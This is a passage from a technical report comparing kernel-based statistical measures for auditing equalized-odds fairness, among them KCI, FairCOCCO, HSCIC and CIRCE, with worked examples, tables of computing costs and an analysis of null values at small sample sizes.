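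EO_k = ‖ p₀(μ_a^0 − μ_b^0) + p₁(μ_a^1 − μ_b^1) ‖,

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two classes in group a.

In the running example, both shares are 0.5 in each group, so EO_k compares the groups' overall predictions. Both have a selection rate of 0.45, so EO_k is 0 for every kernel, even though the groups' error rates differ.

Ni and Huo prove that when Y is independent of S, as it is here, EO_k is proportional to the largest demographic parity gap over a family of predictors. They conclude that minimising EO_k in this case enforces both demographic parity and equalized odds. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version repeats this claim. The running example contradicts the claim about equalized odds, because it satisfies demographic parity but violates equalized odds. Any version of the measure that adds the weighted differences across classes before taking the norm gives 0 here. Taking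 the norm within each class first avoids this, and with a linear kernel on Ŷ the result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

EO_k does correct for a difference in base rates. If the groups have different shares of positives, it compares group b with group a as though both had group a's mix of labels, so a perfect predictor gets 0. Ni and Huo use this to derive a lower bound on the demographic parity gap. The difference between the groups' overall average features is the vector inside the norm above plus

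(p₀ − q₀)(μ_b^0 − μ_b^1),

where q₀ is the share of negatives in group b. If EO_k is near 0, the base rates differ and the predictions distinguish positives from negatives, then demographic parity must fail. For yes/no decisions that satisfy equalized odds, this is the earlier formula (TPR − FPR) · (p_a − p_b).

### Binning a continuous label

When the label is an income or an exam mark, binning reduces the problem to one with a few classes. But people in the same bin still have different values of Y. If Ŷ and S both rise with Y inside the bin, they will be correlated there even if the predictor is fair.

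A Gaussian example gives the size of this error. Let S and e be independent standard normal variables, let Y = S + e, and let Ŷ be Y plus standard normal noise independent of both. Given Y, Ŷ varies only through this noise, which is independent of S, so Ŷ satisfies equalized odds. Over the whole population, Cov(Ŷ, S) = 1, Var(Ŷ) = 3 and Var(S) = 1, so the correlation between Ŷ and S is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

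To find the correlation within a bin, write S = Y/2 + r, where r = (S − e)/2. Because S − e and S + e have zero covariance and are jointly Gaussian, r is independent of Y, and its variance is 1/2. Let v be the variance of Y inside the bin. Then

- Cov(Ŷ, S) = v/2
- Var(Ŷ) = v + 1
- Var(S) = v/4 + 1/2

and the correlation is ρ = v / √((v + 1)(v + 2)).

If we split Y at its median, the variance of Y in each half is v = 2(1 − 2/π) = 0.727, which gives ρ = 0.335.

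The predictor Ŷ + 0.5S is unfair. At a fixed value of Y, S varies only through r, and the predictor varies only through 0.5r plus the noise. Their covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and their variances are 0.5 and 0.25 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.125, so the correlation is 0.25 / √(0.5 × 1.125) = 1/3. The variables are Gaussian at each value of Y, so the conditional HGR is also 1/3.

A median split therefore gives the fair predictor a score of 0.335, slightly more than the unfair predictor's true score of 0.333. The table shows the scores with more bins, each holding the same number of people.

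| Bins of Y | Fair, outermost bins | Fair, innermost bins | Unfair, outermost bins | Unfair, innermost bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 0.252 | 0.050 | 0.511 | 0.370 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.339 |
| Exact conditioning | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

As the number of bins grows, the error shrinks quickly in the middle of the distribution, where the bins become narrow, but slowly in the outermost bins, which extend to infinity. Even with 100 bins, the fair predictor has a correlation of 0.12 in the top bin. The result therefore depends strongly on how the bins are combined. With ten bins, the fair predictor's mean correlation is 0.048, but its maximum is 0.191. HGR within a bin is at least as large as these correlations, so it has the same problem.

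Huang and Liu avoid fixed boundaries by using a conditional version of distance covariance. For each record u, they weight every other record by a Gaussian kernel on the difference between its label and u's, then compute distance covariance with those weights. The population value of the measure is zero only when equalized odds holds.

This is a moving bin with soft edges, so it has a similar error in finite samples. In the Gaussian case, a kernel of bandwidth h gives a neighbourhood in which Y has variance v = 2h²/(2 + h²). The fair predictor's correlation within the neighbourhood is then 0.32 for h = 1, 0.13 for h = 0.5 and 0.03 for h = 0.2. Huang and Liu note that the bandwidth must shrink towards zero as the sample grows for the estimate to converge to the true value.

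Their estimate also weights labels unequally. Before averaging over the records, they multiply the score at each label by 12 times the fourth power of the label's density, following earlier statistical work, because this simplifies the computation. If Y is normal, a label one standard deviation from the mean gets 14% of the weight of a label at the mean, and a label two standard deviations away gets 0.03%. A predictor that is unfair only to people with very high or very low outcomes could therefore score close to zero.

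### Daudin's characterisation

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) points out that when the label Y is continuous, an auditor sees only one pair (Ŷ, S) at each value of Y. Any method must therefore assume that the distribution of the pair changes smoothly with Y. The kernel methods use this assumption to estimate and remove the part of S, and sometimes the part of Ŷ, that Y explains, and then measure the dependence between what is left.

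The theory behind them comes from a 1980 paper by J. J. Daudin. Ŷ and S are conditionally independent given Y if and only if

E[g(Ŷ) · h(S, Y)] = 0

for every function g of the prediction and every function h of S and Y whose average is zero at each value of Y, that is, E[h(S, Y) | Y] = 0. (Both functions must have finite second moments.)

If Ŷ and S are independent given Y, the average of gh at each value of Y is the average of g times the average of h, which is zero because h averages to zero. For the other direction, let g be 1 when Ŷ is in a set A and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1(S ∈ B) − P(S ∈ B | Y) when Y is in a set D and 0 otherwise. The equation then implies that P(Ŷ ∈ A, S ∈ B | Y) − P(Ŷ ∈ A | Y) · P(S ∈ B | Y) averages to zero over D. Since this holds for all A, B and D, the difference is zero at almost every value of Y, which is the definition of conditional independence.

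In the Gaussian case, take g = Ŷ and h = r = S − Y/2. Then E[Ŷ · r] is 0 for the fair predictor and 0.25 for the unfair one, and no binning is needed.

The function h must be able to depend on Y as well as S. In the running example, with S coded as 1 for group a and 0 for group b, h = S − 0.5 has an average of zero in both classes. This h does not detect the violation, because E[Ŷ · h] = 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0. Changing the sign of h in the class Y = 0 gives E[Ŷ · h] = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05.

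### Regressing kernel features on the label

Checking every g and h is impossible, so the kernel methods replace them with kernel features. They first need the conditional mean embedding μ_S(y) = E[ψ(S) | Y = y], the average feature of S at each value of Y. With a linear kernel on S, this is the ordinary regression function E[S | Y = y].

The usual estimate is kernel ridge regression. It predicts the features of a person with label y as a weighted sum of the features of everyone in the sample, where people with similar labels get more weight. If K_Y is the Gram matrix of the labels, the matrix of weights is

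A = K_Y (K_Y + λI)⁻¹,

where λ controls the smoothness of the regression. The residual features are the actual features minus the predicted ones. If L is the Gram matrix of S, the residuals have the Gram matrix

L_res = (I − A) L (I − A), with I − A = λ(K_Y + λI)⁻¹.

The same formula applied to the Gram matrix K of the predictions gives K_res.

Kernel regression of the features on Y includes label classes as a special case. If the kernel on Y equals 1 for two records in the same class and 0 otherwise, the regression predicts the sum of the features in a class divided by n_y + λ, where n_y is the number of records in the class. As λ approaches 0, the prediction becomes the class average, and the residuals become deviations from it. If λ or the bandwidth on Y is too large for a continuous label, the residuals still depend partly on Y, as they do when records are grouped into wide bins of Y.

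### KCI and its weighting kernel

The kernel-based conditional independence statistic (KCI), which Kun Zhang, Jonas Peters and others introduced in 2011, uses the residuals of both variables. He and colleagues explain it with a variant of Daudin's result. Ŷ and S are conditionally independent given Y if and only if, for all functions f, g and w with finite second moments, the average over Y of

w(Y) · Cov(f(Ŷ), g(S) | Y)

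is zero. Here f and g look for dependence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, and w decides which label values count and with which sign.

KCI replaces all three functions with kernel features and adds up the squares. With a weighting kernel k_Y on the label, its value for the population is

KCI = E[ k_Y(Y, Y′) · ⟨C(Y), C(Y′)⟩ ],

where C(y) is the table of covariances between features of Ŷ and features of S at Y = y, and Y′ is the label of a second, independently drawn person. The estimate multiplies three matrices entry by entry, K_res, L_res and the Gram matrix of k_Y, then sums the entries off the diagonal and divides by n(n − 1). With Gaussian kernels on all three variables, KCI is zero only when equalized odds holds.

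The weighting kernel determines whether violations in different classes can cancel. In the running example with linear kernels on Ŷ and S, C(1) = 0.05 and C(0) = −0.05. If κ is the kernel value between the two labels, then

KCI = 0.25 × (0.0025 + 0.0025 − 2κ × 0.0025) = 0.00125 (1 − κ).

| Weighting kernel on Y | κ | KCI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 0.882 | 0.00015 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.607 | 0.00049 |
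| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.00108 |
| 1 if the classes match, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0.00125 |

A wide kernel on Y averages over the classes, so opposite biases in the two classes cancel. If the covariance were instead +0.05 in both classes, KCI would be 0.00125 (1 + κ), and the widest kernel would give the highest value. The best kernel therefore depends on whether the bias has the same direction for every label, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand.

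KCI can involve five kernels, one for each of the three variables and one for each of the two regressions. The original version used a single kernel on Y for both regressions. Later work chose the regression kernels separately and reused one of them as the weighting kernel. He et al. argue that the weighting kernel should be chosen separately, because a kernel that predicts S well from Y may be poor at revealing where the bias lies. They propose a selection method that detects more real dependence but can also cause more false alarms.

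A simpler related measure is the generalised covariance measure (GCM) of Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters. When Ŷ and S are single numbers, GCM regresses each on Y by any method, averages the products of the two residuals and divides by the standard error of that average. In the Gaussian case, the average is 0 for the fair predictor and 0.25 for the unfair one. He et al. show that GCM is almost a special case of KCI with linear kernels on Ŷ and S and a constant weighting kernel, except that KCI ignores the sign of the average and does not divide by the standard error.

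GCM gives 0 in the running example because the residual covariances of 0.05 and −0.05 average to 0. Weighted GCM multiplies each product of residuals by a chosen function w(Y). With w = 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, the average is 0.05. Both versions also miss nonlinear relationships, such as selection rates that rise and then fall with age within every label class.

### The conditional cross-covariance operator and FairCOCCO

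Another route starts from unconditional covariances and subtracts the part that passes through Y. For features of Ŷ, S and Y, the conditional cross-covariance operator is

Σ_ŶS|Y = Σ_ŶS − Σ_ŶY Σ_YY⁻¹ Σ_YS.

In the Gaussian case with linear kernels, every term is a single number. The fair predictor gives 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 and the unfair one gives 1.5 − 2.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. Regression residuals give the same values.

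*Fair Kernel Regression Through Cross-Covariance Operators* (Perez-Suay, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) uses this operator as a measure of equalized odds violations and as a penalty in kernel regression. The paper also introduces a normalised version and interprets the method in terms of Gaussian processes, as earlier work did for the HSIC penalty.

Liu and colleagues build their FairCOCCO score from the whitened form of the operator:

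V_ŶS|Y = V_ŶS − V_ŶY V_YS.

Each V on the right is a table of correlations between whitened features, as in NOCCO. With linear kernels, the unfair predictor has correlations of 0.728 with S and 0.857 with Y, and the correlation between Y and S is 0.707. The operator is then 0.728 − 0.857 × 0.707 = 0.121.

Liu and colleagues get a score between 0 and 1 by squaring the norm of the operator and dividing by the product of the norms of the corresponding operators of each variable with itself. Here those two norms are 1 − 0.857² = 0.265 and 1 − 0.707² = 0.5. The score is 0.121² / (0.265 × 0.5) = 0.111, the square of the conditional correlation of 1/3.

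The subtraction averages over Y, so the plain operator can miss effects that cancel between classes. In the running example with linear kernels, S is uncorrelated with both Ŷ and Y, so V_ŶS|Y is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore replace S with the pair (S, Y) and multiply the kernels on S and Y. The pair has features such as S · Y and S · (1 − Y), whose average conditional covariances with Ŷ are 0.025 and −0.025. Their squares sum to 0.00125, which is the KCI value when the kernel on Y is 1 for matching classes and 0 otherwise. With a characteristic kernel on the pair, the operator is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

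Following the definition of the operator, we can estimate its squared norm as

tr[ R_Ŷ (I − R_Y) R_SY (I − R_Y) ],

where each R is the matrix defined earlier for NOCCO, and R_SY uses the kernel on the pair. The factor I − R_Y plays the same role as I − A above, so the method in effect regresses the features of both Ŷ and (S, Y) on Y. Liu and colleagues use the norm as a training penalty and the normalised score as a metric. They present both in terms of equalized odds. Swapping the variables gives a measure of calibration instead, meaning independence of Y and S given Ŷ.

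The normalisation does not make FairCOCCO scores comparable across all settings. In the earlier example of 200 people with different scores, NOCCO is 1 for any binary S. The norm of Ŷ with itself is √199, about 14, so the unconditional FairCOCCO score is 0.07 whether or not the predictions depend on the group. FairCOCCO scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same kernels, ε and sample size.

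### HSCIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) applies the idea of HSIC at each value of the label. Let μ_ŶS(y) be the average of the products φ(Ŷ) ⊗ ψ(S) at Y = y, where ⊗ multiplies every feature of one variable by every feature of the other. Then

HSCIC(y) = ‖ μ_ŶS(y) − μ_Ŷ(y) ⊗ μ_S(y) ‖².

The result is a curve over Y, which can show the values of Y at which a violation occurs. Averaging the curve over the population gives a single number. Because HSCIC takes the norm before averaging, opposite effects at different labels cannot cancel. With linear kernels in the running example, HSCIC is 0.0025 at both labels, so its average is the same. KCI with the kernel that matches classes is half as large, because it weights each class by the square of its share. With ten equally common classes, KCI would be a tenth of the average HSCIC.

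HSCIC requires three regressions on Y: one for the features of Ŷ, one for the features of S and one for their products. Francesco Quinzan and others used it as a training penalty in 2022, but their goal was a predictor whose output would stay the same if an attribute were different.

### CIRCE

During training, the predictions change at every step, so any regression that involves Ŷ has to be repeated on each batch. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE). Daudin's result requires only h to average zero at each label, so regressing the features of S on Y is enough. That relationship does not depend on the model, so the regression can be done once, before training.

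1. Set aside M records with known S and Y. Choose λ and the width of the kernel on Y by leave-one-out error, which needs no refitting. The error for record i is its squared residual divided by (1 − A_ii)², where A_ii is the weight the regression puts on that record when predicting it.
2. Fit the regression and store the matrices (K_Y + λI)⁻¹ and (K_Y + λI)⁻¹ L (K_Y + λI)⁻¹ for the M records.
3. For each training batch of B records, use the stored matrices to compute the Gram matrix L_res of the residual features of S.
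4. Compute the penalty

CIRCE = tr( K (K_Y ⊙ L_res) ) / (B(B − 1)),

where K and K_Y are the batch's Gram matrices for the predictions and the labels, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The formula comes from averaging, over all records, the product of each record's prediction features, label features and residual features of S, then taking the squared length of that average. The inner product of two records' terms is the product of their three kernel values, and summing over all pairs of records gives the trace. Pogodin and colleagues prove that with sufficiently rich kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true value of CIRCE is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

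CIRCE and KCI have the same population value when the kernels match and the regressions are exact. At each value of Y, the residual features of S average to zero, so subtracting the average feature of Ŷ does not change the value. In the running example with linear kernels on Ŷ and S, CIRCE is also 0.00125 (1 − κ). The two differ when the regressions have errors, and He et al. describe CIRCE as useful for training but generally much worse than KCI as a test.

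Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE, HSCIC and GCM as training penalties. In tests with one-dimensional variables, all three removed almost all the unwanted dependence with nearly the same loss of accuracy. When S had up to 20 dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC performed similarly, while GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. HSCIC got worse as the number of dimensions of Y grew and failed completely at 20.

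The image experiments show that linear residuals can miss nonlinear dependence. A network had to predict a shape's vertical position, Y, without relying on its horizontal position, which predicted Y in the training images but not in the test images. When the two positions had a linear relationship, GCM did about as well as CIRCE. In a second version, the horizontal position was Y + αz², where z was a symmetric random variable playing the role of S. GCM looks for covariance with z, but z and z² have zero covariance, so in theory the penalty doesn't stop the network from using the horizontal position. CIRCE did best here, HSCIC came second, and GCM did poorly and became numerically unstable at large penalty weights. Pogodin and colleagues name equalized odds as a use for CIRCE, but these experiments tested robustness to changed data, not fairness.

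The table lists what each method estimates about Y and where researchers have connected it to equalized odds.

| Method | Regressions on Y | Can opposite effects cancel? | Link to equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure in each label class | None | No | Used in training by *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* |
| Conditional distance covariance | None; weights records by closeness in Y | No | Training penalty of Huang and Liu |
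| GCM | Ŷ and S | Yes | Baseline for Pogodin and colleagues |
| KCI | Features of Ŷ and of S | Only if the weighting kernel is too wide | Named as a use by He and colleagues |
| Conditional cross-covariance, FairCOCCO | Features of Ŷ and of (S, Y) | Not with the pair (S, Y) | Metric and penalty of Liu and colleagues; similar use by Perez-Suay and colleagues |
| HSCIC | Features of Ŷ, of S and of their products | No | Baseline for Pogodin and colleagues |
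| CIRCE | Features of S, once before training | Only if the kernel on Y is too wide | Named as a use by Pogodin and colleagues |

### Conditioning on something other than the label

The same methods can condition on variables other than Y. CONDOR, the ranking audit in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, conditions on legitimate features such as education. Its score is therefore zero when candidates with the same features get the same treatment, even if equalized odds does not hold.

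The choice of conditioning variables can also make the criterion trivial to satisfy. Ritov and colleagues give the example of car insurers that charge more in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Conditioning on zip code treats pricing by zip code as legitimate, so a rule that never uses race directly will pass even if zip code almost determines race. Conditioning on Y alone avoids this problem, provided the recorded outcome is not itself biased.

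## Computing time and memory

Every kernel method in this report finishes in a fraction of a second on the 400 records of the running example. Running time matters when an auditor has 100,000 records, or when training uses the measure as a penalty and recomputes it thousands of times. For n records, running time grows as n² for methods that compare every pair of records, about n³ for kernel regression on the label, and n for methods that describe each record by a short, fixed list of features.

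### Exact HSIC, CKA and kernel regression

Kalinke and Szabó (2023), in *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, note that computing tr(KHLH)/n² by matrix multiplication takes about n³ operations, while summing entry-by-entry products takes only n². CKA needs three such sums, one for HSIC and two for its denominator.

The table counts one kernel value or one multiplication as one operation, and 8 bytes per stored number.

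| | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one Gram matrix | 8 MB | 80 GB |
| Operations for HSIC or CKA, about n² | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Operations for kernel regression, about n³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁵ |

At 100 billion operations a second, 10 billion take a tenth of a second and 10¹⁵ take almost three hours. For HSIC, memory runs out long before time does, but there is no need to store the matrices. If a_i and b_i are the sums of row i in K and L, then

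HSIC = Σ K_ij L_ij / n² + (Σ K_ij)(Σ L_ij) / n⁴ − 2 Σ a_i b_i / n³.

A program can compute each entry of the kernel matrices, add it to the running totals and discard it. It then keeps only two row sums per record, which take 1.6 MB for 100,000 records. Inverting a matrix directly, as kernel regression does, requires holding the whole matrix in memory.

Estimating the null value adds computing time because the auditor has to shuffle S within each label class and recompute the score many times. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of operations is the number of shuffles times n². With the 250 shuffles that Kalinke and Szabó used, 100,000 records take 2.5 trillion operations.

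Splitting the records into m equal label classes cuts computing time and memory from order n² to order n²/m. In the running example, each Gram matrix shrinks from 160,000 entries to two blocks of 40,000. Splitting also lets class averages replace kernel regression. It loses no information with a binary label, but with a continuous label it introduces the binning error described in the previous section.

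### When one pass through the data is enough

HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, so if both kernels have only a few features, we can compute those covariances directly. Take a linear kernel on Ŷ and a categorical S with one 0/1 column per group. If group g has share p_g and mean prediction m_g, and the overall mean is m̄, the covariance between Ŷ and column g is p_g(m_g − m̄). Therefore

HSIC = Σ p_g² (m_g − m̄)².

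This takes one pass through the data and stores one count and one sum per group. For the class Y = 1 in the running example, it gives 0.5² × 0.1² + 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.005, twice the earlier value of 0.0025 because S now has two columns instead of one.

A categorical S is not enough by itself. With a Gaussian kernel on a continuous score, the calculation still compares all pairs of scores. But if both variables take few distinct values, we can first count the records in a table. Let D(u, v) = π(u, v) − π(u)π(v) be the difference between the observed share of each cell and its share under independence. Then

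HSIC = tr(DᵀKDL),

where K and L are now Gram matrices of the distinct values. For a score with 101 possible values and ages in 80 whole years, this takes about 1.5 million multiplications after counting, however many records there are. The result is exact for any kernel.

### Blocks, Nyström points and random Fourier features

When the values are too varied for a table, there are three common approximations.

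The simplest way to reduce computing time is to divide the records into blocks of size B, compute the unbiased HSIC in each block and average the results, which takes time proportional to nB. The unbiased estimator is necessary because averaging does not remove the bias of the trace estimate. The variances that Zhang and colleagues derive imply that, under independence, the standard deviation of the block average is √(n/B) times that of the exact estimate, or about 22 times for 100,000 records in blocks of 200.

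Random Fourier features replace the Gaussian kernel's infinitely many features with s sines and cosines at random frequencies. HSIC is then the sum of the squared entries of an s-by-s covariance matrix, which takes time proportional to ns² to compute from n samples. With 200 features, each approximate kernel value has a standard error of up to 0.07. Halving this error takes four times as many features and sixteen times as much computation. Because the number of features is finite, the approximate kernel is not characteristic, so it could in principle miss some dependence. The method requires a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, which rules out the distance kernel.

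Nyström's method works with any kernel. It picks r records and approximates the features of every other record by weighted sums of the features of those r. Zhang and colleagues' version takes time on the order of r³ + nr². Kalinke and Szabó approximate only the averages that HSIC needs, which reduces the time to r³ + nr. They prove that, when the true HSIC is above zero and the kernel's eigenvalues decay quickly, an r of roughly √n is enough for the error to shrink as fast as that of the exact estimate.

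| Method | Operations | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact HSIC | n² | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Blocks, B = 200 | nB | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Fourier features, s = 50 | ns² | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| Fourier features, s = 200 | ns² | 40 million | 4 billion |
| Nyström, r = √n, Zhang and colleagues | r³ + nr² | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Nyström, r = √n, Kalinke and Szabó | r³ + nr | 63,000 | 63 million |

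With 1,000 records, Fourier features require more computation than calculating HSIC exactly, and the older Nyström estimator with √n points saves no computation at any sample size. In a test with four variables and 1,500 records, Kalinke and Szabó's estimator was twice as fast as exact HSIC and gave equally good results.

The approximation that takes the least computation is not necessarily the best. Zhang and colleagues compared tests using 200 Fourier features, 200 Nyström points or blocks of 200 on up to 10 million records, in which one variable depended weakly and nonlinearly on a vector. The Fourier test needed the fewest records to detect the dependence, followed by the Nyström test and then the block test. When the vector had 100 dimensions and there were 500,000 records, the Fourier test detected the dependence every time, while the Nyström test missed it 80% of the time. A prediction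 score has only one dimension, so it should need far fewer features.

Ni and Huo report the same choice for EO_k, which takes n² operations exactly or time proportional to n with an approximation.

### Conditioning on a continuous label

KCI, HSCIC and FairCOCCO all use kernel regression on Y, or an equivalent matrix inversion, so they take about n³ operations for n records. Ramsey (2026), in *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, considers exact KCI infeasible for finding causal links among 20 variables with 2,000 records. Such a search runs the test on many pairs of variables with many conditioning sets. One inversion for 2,000 records takes only about 8 billion operations, so an auditor who needs a single score can compute it exactly.

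Liu and colleagues reduce the cost of FairCOCCO from n³ to r²n with a low-rank Cholesky decomposition, which approximates a Gram matrix by UUᵀ, where U has n rows and r columns. The pivoted version of the algorithm builds U one column at a time, each time choosing the record that the current approximation represents worst. The whitened matrix that FairCOCCO needs is then

R = U(UᵀU + nεI)⁻¹Uᵀ,

and the matrix to invert is only r by r. For 100,000 records and r = 100, this takes about a billion operations instead of 10¹⁵, and U takes 80 MB.

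The approximation drops the directions in feature space along which the records vary least. Whitening would normally amplify these directions, but ε limits this by giving a direction with variance v a weight of v/(v + ε). Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, so dropping directions with variances far below that changes the score very little. For a yes/no decision, r = 1 is exact because the centred Gram matrix has rank 1.

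Their other shortcut is to compute the penalty on mini-batches during training, which makes each estimate less accurate. Inverting a matrix for a batch of 256 records takes about 17 million operations, so the inversions for one pass through 100,000 records take about 6.6 billion. Their largest dataset had 299,285 records, and one full Gram matrix for it would need about 717 GB of memory.

Random features also speed up the regression. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes two approximations of KCI, RCIT and RCoT, whose running time scales as ns², and warns that their results remain sensitive to the bandwidth and the number of features. Ramsey's test, FFCI, regresses the features of the two tested variables on those of the conditioning variable. By default it uses 100 features for the conditioning variable and 10 for the others, because the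 regression needs a more accurate representation of the conditioning variable.

FFCI also accepts categorical variables, but its encoding of them can hide a violation of equalized odds. For categorical S and Y, it places the 0/1 columns of S next to those of Y instead of multiplying them. In the running example, the regression then leaves almost nothing of the Y columns, and the covariances of 0.05 and −0.05 between Ŷ and S average to zero, as they do in GCM. Multiplying the columns, as Ramsey does in a separate scoring method, would keep the two classes apart.

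### Why CIRCE does its regression before training

HSCIC must refit two of its three regressions at every training step, whereas CIRCE needs only one, fitted before training.

In one of their image experiments, Pogodin and colleagues had 589,824 training images and fitted this regression on M = 5,898 held-out records, about 1% as many. The inversion takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or a few seconds. Using as many records as there are training images would take a million times more operations. Returning the held-out records to the training data made little difference to the results, so the method does not require setting any data aside.

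The saving comes from running fewer images through the network at each step. To fit the features of Ŷ on the same 5,898 records, HSCIC would have to run all of them through the current network at every step, nearly six times as many images as in a batch of B = 1,024. A regression on the batch alone would take less arithmetic, since inverting its matrix takes 1 billion operations while applying the stored matrices takes about BM² = 36 billion, but it would have far fewer records to learn from.

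Pogodin and colleagues also give a version with D random Fourier features, which takes on the order of BD² + B²D operations per batch. With the 512 features they used in their synthetic tests, that would be about 0.8 billion operations here, plus an occasional update of the stored matrices.

### Estimating HGR

Estimating HGR from a binned table takes the least computation. Counting takes n operations, and the singular value decomposition of a table with b bins per variable takes about b³, or 1,000 for ten bins. For a yes/no decision, the formula Var(E[Ŷ | S]) / Var(Ŷ) needs no decomposition.

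Density estimation adds every record's bump to every point of a grid. For two variables with 50 points per axis, this takes 2,500n operations, or 250 million for 100,000 records. Each further variable multiplies the number of grid points by 50, so one prediction and four sensitive attributes would need 312 million points. Liu and colleagues object to fairness methods that rely on density estimation for the same reason.

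With n records and a polynomial of degree d, the least-squares fit in the one-polynomial version takes about nd² operations, or 2.5 million for 100,000 records at degree 5. Giuliani and Lombardi computed this estimate both by least squares and with the iterative solver they use for two polynomials, and least squares was nearly 100 times faster. The two-polynomial problem can also be solved exactly, as in the last step of RDC, using only the covariances of the powers and a small eigenvalue problem. This would also take time proportional to n.

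Neural estimates take the most computation, since each one requires training two networks. Giuliani and Lombardi train them for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) the first time. When the estimate is a training penalty, the networks can start from their previous weights and need only 50 epochs per step. The two-polynomial solver can also start from its previous coefficients. The table gives their average training times in seconds, with these warm starts, on a dual-core laptop without a GPU.

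| Dataset | No constraint | One polynomial | Two polynomials | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 32 | 38 | 70 | 88 |
| Communities | 6 | 12 | 39 | 60 |
| Adult | 15 | 22 | 57 | 73 |

The constraint added 6 to 7 seconds with one polynomial, 33 to 42 with two, and 54 to 58 with neural networks. An auditor scoring a finished model has no weights from an earlier estimate to start from, so each neural estimate takes the full 1,000 epochs. Neural estimates also vary between runs, so the auditor may need several.

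### Costs and settings compared

In the table below, m is the number of equal-sized label classes, b the number of bins, g the number of grid points per axis, k the number of random waves, E the number of epochs and w the number of network weights. The other letters are defined as above. The table omits constant factors. Methods that work within label classes also need bins if Y is continuous.

| Measure | Conditioning on Y | Time | Memory | Settings |
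|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, CKA, exact | Label classes | n²/m | n²/m², or n without storing matrices | Kernels, bandwidths |
| HSIC, CKA, linear kernel on Ŷ and categorical S | Label classes | n | One count and a few sums per group | None |
| HSIC, blocks | Label classes | nB | B² | Kernels, B |
| HSIC, Fourier features | Label classes | ns² | ns | Bandwidths, s, random seed |
| HSIC, Nyström (Kalinke and Szabó) | Label classes | r³ + nr | nr | Kernels, r, choice of points |
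| EO_k | Reweighted label classes | n² | n² | Kernel |
| Conditional distance covariance | Weights by closeness in Y | n³ if computed directly | n² | Bandwidth on Y |
| KCI, HSCIC | Kernel regression | n³ | n² | Kernels, λ |
| RCIT, FFCI | Regression on random features | ns² + s³ | ns | Bandwidths, λ, s, random seed |
| FairCOCCO, exact | Matrix inversion | n³ | n² | Kernels, ε |
| FairCOCCO, low rank | Low-rank inversion | nr² | nr | Kernels, ε, r |
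| CIRCE | One regression before training | M³ once, then BM² + B²M per batch | M² | Kernels, λ, M |
| HGR, binned table | Label classes | n + b³ | b² | Bins |
| HGR, density on a grid | Label classes | ng² + g³ | g² | Bump width, g |
| HGR, RDC | Label classes | n log n + nk² | nk | k, frequency scale, random seed |
| HGR, one polynomial | Label classes | nd² | nd | d |
| HGR, two polynomials | Label classes | nd² per solver step | nd | Two degrees |
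| HGR, two networks | Label classes | nEw | n + w | Network design, learning rate, E, random seed |

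## How many records a reliable score needs

If a predictor satisfies equalized odds, its true HSIC, CKA and HGR are zero in every label class. Estimates from a sample are almost never zero, because chance makes the groups' rates differ slightly, and squaring or taking a maximum turns a difference in either direction into a positive score. The average estimate when there is no dependence, called the null value, depends on the sample size and the measure. An auditor needs to know it before interpreting a score.

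### The null value for two binary variables

Suppose the class Y = 1 of the running example had only 20 records, 10 in each group, and the predictor selected 8 people from group a and 6 from group b. The rates are still 0.8 and 0.6, so CKA is still 0.048. We can see what chance alone would produce by keeping the 14 selections and 6 rejections fixed and assigning the group labels at random. The table lists every possible result.

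| Selected in group a | Size of gap | Share of assignments | CKA | HGR | Unbiased HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | −0.0033 |
| 6 or 8 | 0.2 | 49% | 0.048 | 0.218 | −0.0003 |
| 5 or 9 | 0.4 | 13% | 0.190 | 0.436 | 0.0085 |
| 4 or 10 | 0.6 | 1% | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.0232 |

A gap of 0.2 or more appears in 63% of the random assignments. Their average CKA is 0.053, slightly above the unfair predictor's score. With 20 records in a label class, the violation in the running example can't be distinguished from chance.

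The average follows from a short calculation. Centre Ŷ and S, rescale each so that its squares add up to 1, and call the results a and b. Pearson's correlation is then r = Σ aᵢbᵢ. Shuffling b only reorders its values, so the average of bᵢ² over all shuffles is 1/n. Because the values of b add up to zero, the average of bᵢbⱼ for two different records is −1/(n(n − 1)). The products aᵢaⱼ over all pairs of different records add up to −1 for the same reason. Therefore

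average of r² = 1/n + 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1).

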